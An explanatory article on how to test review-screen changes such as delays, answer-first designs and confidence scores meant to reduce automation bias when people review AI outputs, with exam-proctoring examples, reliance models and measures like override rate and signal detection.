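# Testing Interface Changes That Aim to Improve Human Review of AI Outputs

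## Human review of AI outputs and the interface changes meant to improve it

Many organisations have a reviewer, a person who accepts, changes or rejects an AI system's output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist confirms or changes a suggested reading of a scan, or a caseworker approves a proposed benefit decision. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes an example from the Duolingo English Test, an exam that people take at home on their own computers. Software monitors how each candidate types and raises an alert when the keystrokes look more like copying than composing. The alert points to a moment in the recording. A trained proctor, who is the reviewer in this case, watches that part of the video and upholds or rejects the alert.

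A reviewer can make two kinds of error. Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, as when a proctor upholds an alert against a candidate who was typing honestly. That candidate may lose a university place or a visa. Underreliance means rejecting an AI output that is right, as when a proctor dismisses an alert against a candidate who did copy. The candidate then receives a valid certificate, which harms everyone who trusts the certificate. Experience doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will avoid either error. At Duolingo, experienced proctors upheld half of the false alerts that researchers had planted in their work.

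A new review screen can easily reduce one kind of error, accepting wrong outputs, while increasing the other, rejecting right ones. Suppose a proctor reviews 100 alerts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and upholds them all. The proctor makes 20 errors, all from overreliance. Now suppose a new screen makes the proctor more cautious but no better at spotting wrong alerts, so the proctor rejects a quarter of the alerts roughly at random. That removes 5 wrong alerts and 20 right ones. Someone who counts only wrongly upheld alerts will see a 25% improvement, from 20 to 15, but total errors have risen from 20 to 35. A test of any interface change should therefore check whether it helps reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones or only makes them accept fewer (or more) outputs overall.

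### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without enough checking, can be very strong even in people who are good at the task. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI system's suggested scores beside them. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

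*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments, including that one, with 19,774 participants in total. Healthcare was the most common setting. The review identified trust in the system and the complexity of the task as the main causes of automation bias. People trust a system more when they see it do well early on and when its advice shows no sign of uncertainty. High workload and time pressure add to the bias, and people who see the AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to accept a wrong one. Professional experience and knowledge of the subject protect best against the bias, though only partly. In a study of 9,000 people, those who knew a moderate amount about AI over-relied on it, those who knew very little tended to avoid it, and those who knew most struck the best balance. Effort spent on checking also protects against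 the bias. In a study of hiring decisions, warning people that the system could err made them check more, but stressing their personal responsibility had no significant effect.

Three of the 35 studies, whose participants included police officers and mental health practitioners, found confirmation bias instead. People accepted the recommendations that matched what they already believed and doubted the rest. This matters for interface design because reviewers with firm prior opinions may spend any extra time defending them. Romeo and Conti respond that these three studies cannot explain why some people say they distrust an AI system but follow its wrong advice anyway, as radiologists did in another of the experiments. Both tendencies are probably real, and which one dominates may depend on how strong the reviewer's prior opinion is.

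The most common measure of automation bias in the 35 studies was agreement with incorrect AI recommendations. This captures overreliance but not underreliance, so the warier proctor in the example above would appear to have improved.

### Four changes to the review screen

An organisation can try to reduce overreliance through training, staffing or a better model, but changing the interface is often cheaper. The usual options are the four changes below. The example for each is a proctor opening a flagged exam session.

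A response delay is a deliberate wait before the AI output appears. The session opens and the recording is there to watch, but the alert shows up only after, say, 20 seconds. Whatever the proctor notices in that time, the proctor notices without knowing what the detector found. (The proctor may also spend the 20 seconds looking out of the window.)

A minimum dwell time is a period after the output appears when the reviewer cannot yet accept it. For example, a proctor might see an alert immediately, but the button for upholding it stays grey for 20 seconds. The proctor already knows the detector's verdict, so they may spend the extra time checking it, or may not use the time at all. If the reject button doesn't stay grey too, rejecting becomes the fastest way through the queue, which gives a tired reviewer a reason to reject that has nothing to do with the case.

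A response delay gives the reviewer time alone with the case before the AI's answer appears, whereas a minimum dwell time gives the reviewer time with the case and the answer together. Evidence for one is therefore weak evidence for the other, even though a project plan might describe either as "add a 20-second delay" and both could take the same amount of staff time.

An answer-first design hides the AI output until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. The proctor watches the recording, enters "copying" or "no copying", and only then sees the alert, usually with a chance to revise. This is harder to idle through than a response delay, because the reviewer has to enter a judgment to continue. However, the proctor uses the alert to find which moment of a long recording to watch, and hiding it completely removes that information. A designer could show the moment and withhold the accusation,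 although being sent to a particular minute already hints that something happened there.

Researchers call interface steps that interrupt quick acceptance "cognitive forcing functions". In one experiment that Romeo and Conti cover, Buçinca and colleagues tested a version called "wait" and another called "update", in which people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion.

A confidence display is any number, colour, label or wording that shows the reviewer how likely an output is to be right, such as "87% likely", an amber bar, or the word "possible" in front of "copy-typing". It adds information without changing the timing of the review. Unlike a fixed wait, which is the same for every case, it can differ between strong and weak alerts, so it could in principle help reviewers focus their doubt on the outputs most likely to be wrong. That depends on the confidence being calibrated, so that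 outputs marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. A badly calibrated display will lead reviewers to doubt the wrong outputs.

### A/B tests and before-and-after comparisons

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns people or cases to two or more versions of an interface and compares the outcomes. Large websites run them constantly. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024), a paper from YouTube, describes a typical design in which the company diverts a small share of its traffic, perhaps 1%, into the experiment. Half of those users keep the existing version and half get the new one. With 40 proctors, an organization could draw lots so that 20 keep the old screen and 20 get the one with the minimum dwell time. Software engineers tend to reserve the term for tests on the real users of a running system, and *A/B Testing* (2023), a review of that literature, defines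 it that way. The same logic applies in a laboratory where volunteers get one of two screens at random.

The reason for the lottery is easiest to see in the notation of potential outcomes, which *Leveraging covariate adjustments at scale in online A/B testing* (2023) uses for online experiments. Take N cases. For case n, let Yₙ(0) be 1 if the reviewer would decide correctly on the old screen and 0 if not, and let Yₙ(1) be the same thing for the new screen. The effect of the new screen on that case is Yₙ(1) − Yₙ(0), and the average effect is

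ATE = (1/N) × Σ [Yₙ(1) − Yₙ(0)]

where ATE stands for average treatment effect. Nobody can compute this directly, because a given reviewer meets a given case on one screen or the other, and half of every pair is missing. Random assignment gets around the gap. It makes the cases on the two screens alike on average, in difficulty and in everything else, so the share of correct decisions on the new screen minus the share on the old one is a fair estimate of the ATE. The UK's College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* guidance for police forces that adopt AI tools puts the point in terms of groups: after random assignment, the tool is the only difference one should expect between them.

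A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a new screen from other differences between the two periods. Suppose every proctor uses the old screen in May and the new one in June, and the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, doubles. The new screen may have caused the increase. But the supplier may have updated the detector on 1 June so that it raises more false alerts, and proctors would then reject more alerts even if their judgment hadn't changed. The candidates may have been different in June, or some proctors may have left. If managers introduced the new screen because May was unusually bad, there is also the problem that an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a better one regardless of what anyone does. In an A/B test, all of this affects both groups at once, so it doesn't explain a difference between them.

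A randomised test of a new screen still needs a clearly defined comparison and a suitable outcome measure. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* asks evaluators to describe the comparison group clearly, including what "business as usual" consists of. If the old screen already showed a confidence score, a test of a minimum dwell time measures the effect of adding the wait to the score, and the result may not hold for a screen without a score. An A/B test that compares only override rates can reliably show whether reviewers reject more outputs, but not whether they reject the right ones. Measuring that requires cases with known answers, which is why some organisations mix calibration cases into ordinary work.

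### Why organisations care

Some of the reasons to test these changes are practical. A wrong output that gets past the reviewer affects a candidate, a patient or a benefit claimant, and it goes out in the organisation's name. Engineers can also use approvals as data to improve the model, and Lee points out that a reviewer who approves without thinking then gives the model false confirmation of its own mistakes. But a 20-second wait on 1,000 cases a day takes up about five and a half hours of staff time, so an organisation should want to know what benefit the wait brings.

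Another reason is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets rules for human oversight of the systems the Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The design must also help them keep in mind that people may follow such a system by reflex or trust it too much, which the article calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement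 and border control.

These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

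Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, but it doesn't mention delays or confidence scores, or set a figure for how many wrong outputs a reviewer should catch. The hiring study suggests that the requirement has some value, because people check more when they are aware of possible errors. But workload and time pressure also contribute to the bias, and a software provider has little control over how many cases a customer's staff must clear in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

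In its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examines a dozen assumptions that it considers flawed. These include the beliefs that automation does not influence human judgment, that a decision stops being automated once a person supervises it, and that people and machines work better in combination. One of its examples is VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not show whether the officers were inattentive, because perfect reviewers would also follow the recommendation in 95% of cases if the tool were right that often.

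The Supervisor's remedies overlap with the four interface changes. It wants reviewers to have enough time and systems to provide confidence scores. For tasks that are not urgent, it suggests that organisations might ask for the reviewer's decision before showing the system's. It also warns that details as small as the colours on the screen can lead people to accept outputs too quickly. It is clear, too, that there are limits to what interface design can achieve. Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers had the formal power to override the result. Many had too many clients and too little training to use that power. Some local managers discouraged overrides or prohibited them outright, and where they were prohibited, advisers could not correct a classification even if they recognised it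 was wrong.

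## Why a delay or a confidence score might change a reviewer's judgment

Whether a delay helps depends on why reviewers accept wrong outputs. Researchers have proposed three explanations. Reviewers may decide too quickly to think, they may start from the AI's answer and not move far enough from it, or they may have concluded, with some reason, that checking isn't worth the effort. All three could apply to the same reviewer, but they have different implications for how long a delay should be, where it should go, and when to expect no effect.

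### Interrupting quick judgment

Dual-process theory, from psychology, divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind that relies on rules of thumb (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind that takes effort (System 2). In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) apply the theory to AI advice. They argue that people form a general impression of how competent the system is and apply it to every case, rarely analysing each recommendation. Adding an explanation may not help, because people can treat its presence as a sign of competence.

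Buçinca and colleagues take their remedy, the cognitive forcing function, from medicine. Many diagnostic errors seem to come from bias and poor synthesis of information rather than missing knowledge, so clinicians have tried checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies suggesting that these interruptions improve diagnosis more than teaching clinicians about bias does.

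If this account is right, the interruption matters more than its length. A pause, a checklist or a question could each work if it gets the reviewer to start analysing. A wait should not help a proctor who already studies each recording carefully, or one who does not use the time to think. It might even do harm, because quick pattern-matching is an important part of expertise, and time to reason can lead a proctor to abandon a correct first impression.

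### Adjusting too little from the AI's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people start from the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat the AI's output as the anchor in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They draw on work by Epley and Gilovich, who argued that time pressure and mental load lead people to adjust too little, and by Lieder and colleagues, who modelled stopping early as a rational trade-off between accuracy and time.

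On this account, the length of the wait does matter, because each extra second after the output appears allows a little more adjustment. Disagreement with wrong outputs should therefore rise gradually, which supports a minimum dwell time. A response delay would have to work differently, because the reviewer has no anchor until the output appears. The reviewer could use the delay to form a view, and then start from that view instead of the AI's.

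Extra time should not change a reviewer's judgment if the reviewer has no reason to move away from the anchor. Rastogi and colleagues hypothesize that more time leads to more adjustment only when the person has the knowledge to give a different answer. For example, a proctor who can't tell copying from composing on video still won't be able to with 20 more seconds.

### Deciding whether to check

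The cost-benefit account treats overreliance as a choice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain from getting it right, and rely on the AI when the effort isn't worth it. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the true exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time.

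When participants saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in hard ones, where tracing a route unaided takes the most work. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to check than a highlighted path, and people who got them accepted more wrong answers. Overreliance was also lower when participants earned 50 cents for a correct maze than when they earned one cent. In an exploratory condition, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the AI's mistake obvious. Overreliance fell to zero in that condition, although it included only 15 people.

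The blue path made answers easy to check by showing where they went wrong, so it gave people a reason to reject wrong answers but not right ones. A delay doesn't show where an answer is wrong, so it may make reviewers warier without making them better. However, the puzzles were low-stakes, the explanations were perfectly accurate, and few real review tasks have errors that can be marked so clearly.

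Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, reduce the choice to one inequality. A rational reviewer accepts the output without working on the case when

P(AI right) ≥ P(reviewer right) − effort / (reward + penalty)

where the reward is for a correct decision and the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a proctor would be right 85% of the time after working through a case, and the alert is right 75% of the time. Set the reward and the penalty at 1 each and the effort at 0.3. The proctor then accepts anything that is at least 70% likely to be right (0.85 − 0.3/2), including this alert, despite being the better judge. No bias is involved, and the proctor may know all of these numbers. If most of the harm from a mistake falls on the candidate, the proctor's own penalty is small and the threshold drops further.

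Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions work by making it more burdensome to rely on the AI without checking. In the example, a proctor who has to wait out a 20-second dwell time anyway gives up less by using that time to check. If that cuts the extra effort of checking from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold rises to 80% and the proctor checks the alert. But if the proctor can answer email during the wait, the proctor will still do better to accept the alert without checking.

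A wait can also be too short to matter. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search. An error takes κ minutes to find on average, costs R minutes to repair if found, and costs c minutes later if missed. The best checking time is

V = κ × ln(q / q†), with q† = κ / (c − R)

where q is the error rate the reviewer believes in, and checking isn't worthwhile when q is below q†. With Lijo's illustrative figures (κ = 5, R = 10, c = 600), q† is about 0.85%. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a well-informed reviewer checks each one for about 12 minutes. A reviewer who thinks that only 1% are wrong checks for about 50 seconds and misses ten times as many errors. A 20-second minimum would affect neither of them. Telling the over-trusting reviewer the true error rate would.

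Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can determine whether a rational worker checks the AI's work or accepts it unchecked. A reviewer close to the point of switching between the two might therefore respond to a few seconds of delay, while a colleague far from it would not respond to a minute.

The anchoring and cost-benefit accounts overlap, since Lieder and colleagues also explain early stopping by the effort of continuing. The cost-benefit account differs most clearly from the dual-process account. If reviewers aren't thinking, interrupting them should help even when their incentives stay the same. If they have decided that checking isn't worth the effort, an interruption that changes neither the effort nor the rewards should help little, and easier checking or higher stakes should help more.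 The bonus result in the maze studies favours the cost-benefit account but doesn't rule out the others.

### How much weight the reviewer gives the AI

Rastogi and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of anchoring. It starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, and adds an exponent to each term. For a proctor deciding whether a candidate copied, it reads:

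odds of copying = (evidence from recording)^α × (evidence from alert)^β × (prior odds)^γ

For each piece of evidence, the formula uses how likely the proctor thinks it would be if the candidate had copied, divided by how likely it would be if not. When α, β and γ all equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule and the proctor weighs everything correctly. The proctor gives the alert too much weight when β is above 1, which represents anchoring, and gives their prior opinion too much weight when γ is above 1, which represents confirmation bias.

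Suppose the prior odds are even. The recording is three times as likely for an honest candidate as for a copier, so its ratio is 1/3. The proctor believes an alert is twice as likely for a copier as for an honest candidate, so the alert's ratio is 2.

- With β = 1, the odds are 1/3 × 2 = 2/3. The probability of copying is 40%, and the proctor rejects the alert.
- With β = 2, the odds are 1/3 × 2² = 4/3. The probability of copying is 57%, and the proctor upholds it.

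The proctor has seen the same recording both times, and only the weight on the alert differs. If the recording had favoured honest typing by 6 to 1, the proctor would reject the alert even with β = 2, since the odds would be 4/6. If the recording had been uninformative, the proctor would uphold the alert under either value, which is why de-anchoring can't help a reviewer who has no evidence. Reducing β from 2 to 1 therefore changes only decisions where the reviewer has contrary evidence of moderate strength, so it is more selective than general wariness.

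The model assumes that the recording and the alert are independent evidence once one knows whether the candidate copied, which is doubtful if both reflect the same odd typing rhythm. It also doesn't derive the effect of time on β. Rastogi and colleagues went on to test, with crowdworkers, the hypothesis that more time lowers β. But β can also be too low. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Suppose the correct ratio for an alert is 4 and the recording is again 3 to 1 against copying. With β = 1 the proctor upholds the alert, at odds of 4/3, but with β = 0.5 the odds fall to 2/3 and the proctor rejects it. An interface that lowered this proctor's β further would worsen the underreliance.

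### Which cases should get the time

Review time is limited, so Rastogi and colleagues ask how to divide it. They split cases by whether the AI's confidence is high or low, and propose giving high-confidence cases the shortest allowable time and low-confidence cases all the time left over. For example, suppose a proctor has an average of 30 seconds per alert, 30% of alerts are low-confidence, and the minimum is 15 seconds. Each high-confidence alert then gets 15 seconds and each low-confidence alert gets 65.

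The proof is short because the assumption behind it is strong. More time must never reduce accuracy on low-confidence cases, and it must never *increase* accuracy on high-confidence cases. The reasoning is that extra time makes people disagree more with the AI, whether or not it is right. Accuracy is

P(agree | AI right) × P(AI right) + P(disagree | AI wrong) × P(AI wrong)

Suppose that extra time lowers a reviewer's agreement with right outputs from 98% to 94% and with wrong outputs from 80% to 60%. If the AI is right 55% of the time, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 62.9% to 69.7%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls from 94.1% to 91.3%, because there are many more right outputs to reject by mistake. With these figures, extra time helps only if the AI is right less than about 83% of the time.

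The claim about high-confidence cases is the weak point. If extra time let a skilled reviewer catch more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, it would improve accuracy in all cases, including high-confidence ones, contrary to the assumption. The best division of time would then depend on how much accuracy each group of cases gained per second. Rastogi and colleagues also advise against cutting the time on high-confidence cases to zero, since an AI's confidence is only an estimate and may be badly calibrated.

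### What a confidence score adds

A confidence score could also change a proctor's judgment under each of the three accounts. An unusually low score might jolt the proctor out of routine. In the cost-benefit inequality, the score supplies the AI's chance of being right, so the proctor can save effort for the cases where it is worthwhile. In the Bayesian model, the score changes the ratio for the alert. With even prior odds, a calibrated 80% corresponds to a ratio of 4, and a calibrated 55% to about 1.2. If the recording is 3 to 1 against copying, even the anchored proctor with β = 2 rejects an alert marked 55%, because squaring its ratio gives only about 1.5.

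However, knowing that an output is doubtful helps only a reviewer who can do better than the AI. The table below shows how two imaginary reviewers handle 100 outputs with perfectly calibrated scores. Both accept every output marked 95% and judge those marked 60% for themselves.

| | Outputs | AI right | Reviewer A right, alone | Reviewer B right, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked 95% | 80 | 76 | 60 | 72 |
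| Marked 60% | 20 | 12 | 16 | 10 |
| All outputs | 100 | 88 | 76 | 82 |
| Accept the 95% group, decide the 60% group | 100 | – | 92 | 86 |

Reviewer A is much worse than the AI overall but raises the total from 88 to 92, while Reviewer B, who is better than A overall, lowers it from 88 to 86. A has complementary knowledge, which fills in where the AI is weak. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who has treated a patient for years and knows things that no medical AI could find in its data. An organisation that measures only its reviewers' overall accuracy can't tell which of them raise the total and which lower it.

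Calibration isn't enough on the AI's side either. In the table, the AI could mark every output 88% and be perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer couldn't use that score to decide which outputs to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports this problem to some extent in real data, with right and wrong answers receiving heavily overlapping confidence scores on some of its datasets.

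In practice, reviewers also don't know the numbers in such a table. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that this matters even for a perfectly rational person, who would gain from any new information in the AI's predictions if they knew exactly how those predictions related to the truth. When they are unsure of the AI's quality, it is much harder to find a rule that uses the predictions and still guarantees an improvement over ignoring them. Software that decides which cases to send to a person has a similar problem. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that it needs detailed information about where the person and the AI each do better, which is impossible to get when the person relies on information that the software can't observe. A low confidence score indicates that the AI may do badly on a case, but not whether the person would do better.

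### When a calibrated score still misleads

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, point out that a reviewer who has useful knowledge and responds sensibly to a perfectly calibrated score may still be unable to make the best decisions. Responding sensibly here means that a higher score, or a stronger suspicion of the reviewer's own, never makes the reviewer less likely to decide that the candidate copied.

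Their proof uses a small example, which fits the exam setting if the score is the detector's estimate of the chance that the candidate copied. Before seeing the score, the proctor watches the recording and feels low, medium or high suspicion. The table gives the true chance of copying for each combination of suspicion and score, using illustrative probabilities of 20% and 80%. Each filled cell holds one sixth of the cases, and the combinations with empty cells never occur.

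| Proctor's own suspicion | Score 40% | Score 50% | Score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, because the columns average 40%, 50% and 80%. The proctor's instincts are reasonable too, because the chance of copying rises with suspicion, from 20% to 50% to 60% across the rows. But in the bottom row, where the proctor is highly suspicious, the chance of copying falls from 80% to 20% as the score rises from 40% to 50%. This could happen if the candidates in the 50% cell have an unfamiliar keyboard, which looks strange on video and confuses the detector, while those in the 40% cell are practised cheats who have learned to type naturally.

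The best possible decisions here are right 80% of the time, but they require the proctor to uphold the alert when the score is 40% and reject it when the score is 50%. A proctor whose trust rises with the score can't do that and is right at most 70% of the time. This still beats the detector and the proctor working alone, which are each right 60% of the time, so the score is useful even though it is misleading. The word "rational" doesn't quite fit the proctor's rule, because a rational person who had seen the table would abandon it, but nobody sees the table. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that the pattern is stylised, but they show that one such reversal is enough to prevent this kind of proctor from making the best decisions.

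Alignment rules out such reversals. A score is perfectly aligned with the reviewer's own confidence if the true chance of copying never falls when the score, the reviewer's suspicion, or both go up. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that under perfect alignment some sensible rule is also the best one, and that small violations of alignment reduce accuracy only slightly.

They also show how to achieve this with a method called multicalibration, which calibrates the score separately within each level of the reviewer's confidence, not just on average across all levels. In the example, a highly suspicious proctor would see 80% where the screen used to show 40%, and 20% where it used to show 50%. The system needs the proctor's level of suspicion before it displays anything, so the screen must use a form of answer-first design that records confidence as well as a verdict. The system also needs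 enough past cases with known answers at every level of suspicion. If the method works perfectly, the score already includes the proctor's judgment, and the proctor does best by following it.

Aligned scores should also be easier to learn to use. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study someone who learns from repeated cases, and measure how far their decisions fall short of the best possible ones in total. With H levels of human confidence, B possible scores and T cases, the worst-case shortfall is at least of the order of √(H × B × T). Under perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps it to the order of √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on the number of possible scores. With three levels of suspicion and ten possible scores, a proctor would have to learn 30 combinations without alignment, but only three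 cut-offs with it, one for each level of suspicion.

An experiment in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) supports the link between alignment and better decisions. The learning result assumes that people find out the right answer after every case, but a proctor seldom learns whether a candidate copied.

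## Measuring review: override rate, review time and accuracy on calibration cases

The organisation also seldom learns whether the candidate copied, which limits what it can measure. Its software can easily record how often reviewers override the AI and how long they take. But the organisation can check whether they rejected the right outputs only in cases where someone knows the correct answer.

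### Override rate

Let p be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, H the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and F the share of right outputs that they override. A perfect reviewer has H = 1 and F = 0. The override rate is

pH + (1 − p)F

which adds good overrides and bad ones together. In a yes/no decision, overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer, and overriding a right output always gives a wrong one. Compared with accepting everything, review therefore changes accuracy by

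pH − (1 − p)F

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) sets out this framework, rewritten here in terms of H and F. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts, 100 of them wrong, and an organisation tries two versions of the review screen.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts overridden | 40 of 100 (H = 0.40) | 50 of 100 (H = 0.50) |
| Right alerts overridden | 18 of 900 (F = 0.02) | 90 of 900 (F = 0.10) |
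| Override rate | 5.8% | 14.0% |
| Final accuracy | 92.2% | 86.0% |
| Change from accepting everything | +2.2 points | −4.0 points |

Proctors override alerts more than twice as often with Version B. They catch ten more wrong alerts but also reject 72 more right ones, and the organisation would have made fewer mistakes by upholding every alert without review. A manager who worries about automation bias might well prefer Version B anyway, because of its higher override rate.

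The same override rate can occur with a wide range of final accuracies. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, the AI is right 70% of the time and the reviewer overrides 30% of its outputs, so final accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. In the table, Version B's override rate of 14% is compatible with any final accuracy from 76% to 96%.

Only extreme override rates are informative. If the rate is more than twice the AI's error rate (above 20% here), review must be lowering accuracy, because even a reviewer who catches every wrong output is rejecting more right outputs than wrong ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, points out that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it. A proctor who rejects every tenth alert without watching the recording would have an override rate that exactly matches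 the AI's error rate, so a match doesn't show that review is working.

An auditor can estimate how much review changes accuracy by rechecking only the overridden cases, because the change depends only on the number of correct overrides minus the number of wrong ones. With Version B, the auditor would recheck 140 alerts, find 50 correct overrides and 90 wrong ones, and conclude that review had reduced the number of correct decisions by 40. The auditor still couldn't work out H, because the errors that reviewers missed are among the 860 alerts they upheld.

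It also works only for yes/no decisions, because when there are more than two options, a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. If that happened in half of Version A's 40 correct overrides, the gain would shrink from 22 cases to 2.

### Accuracy and calibration cases

Final accuracy, the share of decisions that are right after review, is closer to what an organisation wants. But when the AI is usually right, accepting more of its outputs can raise accuracy. If the proctors using Version B stopped reviewing and upheld every alert, accuracy would rise from 86% to 90%, but they would catch no wrong alerts. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an interface change can raise accuracy just by making people follow the AI more. So a test should report H and F alongside accuracy.

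All three measures require calibration cases, which are cases with known answers. For the exam, a calibration case could be a recording of a volunteer typing honestly, with a false alert attached. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking over time what share of planted faults reviewers catch, and periodically testing reviewers without the AI to check that they can still do the task.

Some calibration cases must contain correct outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) explains that a test that scores only caught errors rewards suspicion. It recommends including surprising but true statements alongside the errors, so that candidates who change everything that looks odd lose marks. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI.

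The mix of cases also affects the result. Suppose half of the calibration cases are wrong, and H and F stay the same. Version A then scores 69% and Version B scores 70%, even though Version B is six points worse in live work. Measuring H and F separately on the calibration cases, then putting them into the formulas with the value of p from live work, corrects for this.

Finding p requires auditing ordinary outputs, including those that reviewers accepted, and a low error rate is hard to establish. As a rule of thumb, if an auditor checks n outputs and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/n. Lijo applies this to 140 briefs in which no errors were found, which shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 2.1%. Even this bound is optimistic, because it treats the briefs as independent when they came from just 20 sets of documents.

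H and F can differ between calibration cases and live work. Lijo cites evidence that results on planted errors can overstate how many real errors reviewers would detect, and that people find rare targets harder to spot than common ones. A calibration set full of obvious errors could therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors in live work, because its errors are both easier to spot and more common.

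Realistic errors take some effort to make. When Peh and colleagues instructed a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused, and its explanation sometimes revealed the planned error. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied, choosing types common in machine-written summaries, such as claims that aren't in the source. Unrealistic errors affect an A/B test less than an absolute score, because both groups see the same cases. The test could still mislead if one version of the interface helped only with the kind of error the researchers planted.

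### Discrimination and the criterion

When a reviewer becomes warier, H and F usually rise together. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, offers a way to separate wariness from skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring AI systems in terms of this theory.

The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the output is wrong. Wrong outputs produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer overrides when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both come from H and F:

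d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. A higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before overriding.

For Version A, z(H) is −0.25 and z(F) is −2.05, so d′ is about 1.80 and c is about 1.15. For Version B, z(H) is 0 and z(F) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.28 and c is about 0.64. Proctors using Version B are therefore more inclined to override alerts and worse at telling which ones are wrong.

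We can use the theory to estimate how much each change matters. If proctors using Version A had kept the same discrimination but lowered their criterion until they caught 50 wrong alerts, they would have rejected about 32 right ones, and their accuracy would have been 91.8%. Greater readiness to override therefore accounts for about 14 of the 72 extra right alerts that Version B's proctors reject, and worse discrimination accounts for the other 58.

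No single criterion is best for every job. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the threshold, which is the point where the evidence is β\* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one:

β\* = (1 − p)/p × (stake in a right output) / (stake in a wrong output)

Each stake is the benefit of handling that kind of output correctly plus the harm of handling it incorrectly. If 10% of alerts are wrong and the stakes are equal, β\* is 9. That corresponds to a c of 1.22 for someone who discriminates as well as the proctors using Version A, so their c is already close to the ideal.

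Suppose that ten times as much is at stake in a wrong alert, because an honest student will lose a visa if it is upheld. β\* falls to 0.9, and the same proctors should catch about 83 of the 100 wrong alerts while rejecting 180 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy would drop to about 80%, well below that of the AI alone, but this would still be the best policy. So a screen that changes only the criterion may be an improvement if reviewers were too accepting before. But telling reviewers about the stakes might achieve the same thing without a 20-second wait.

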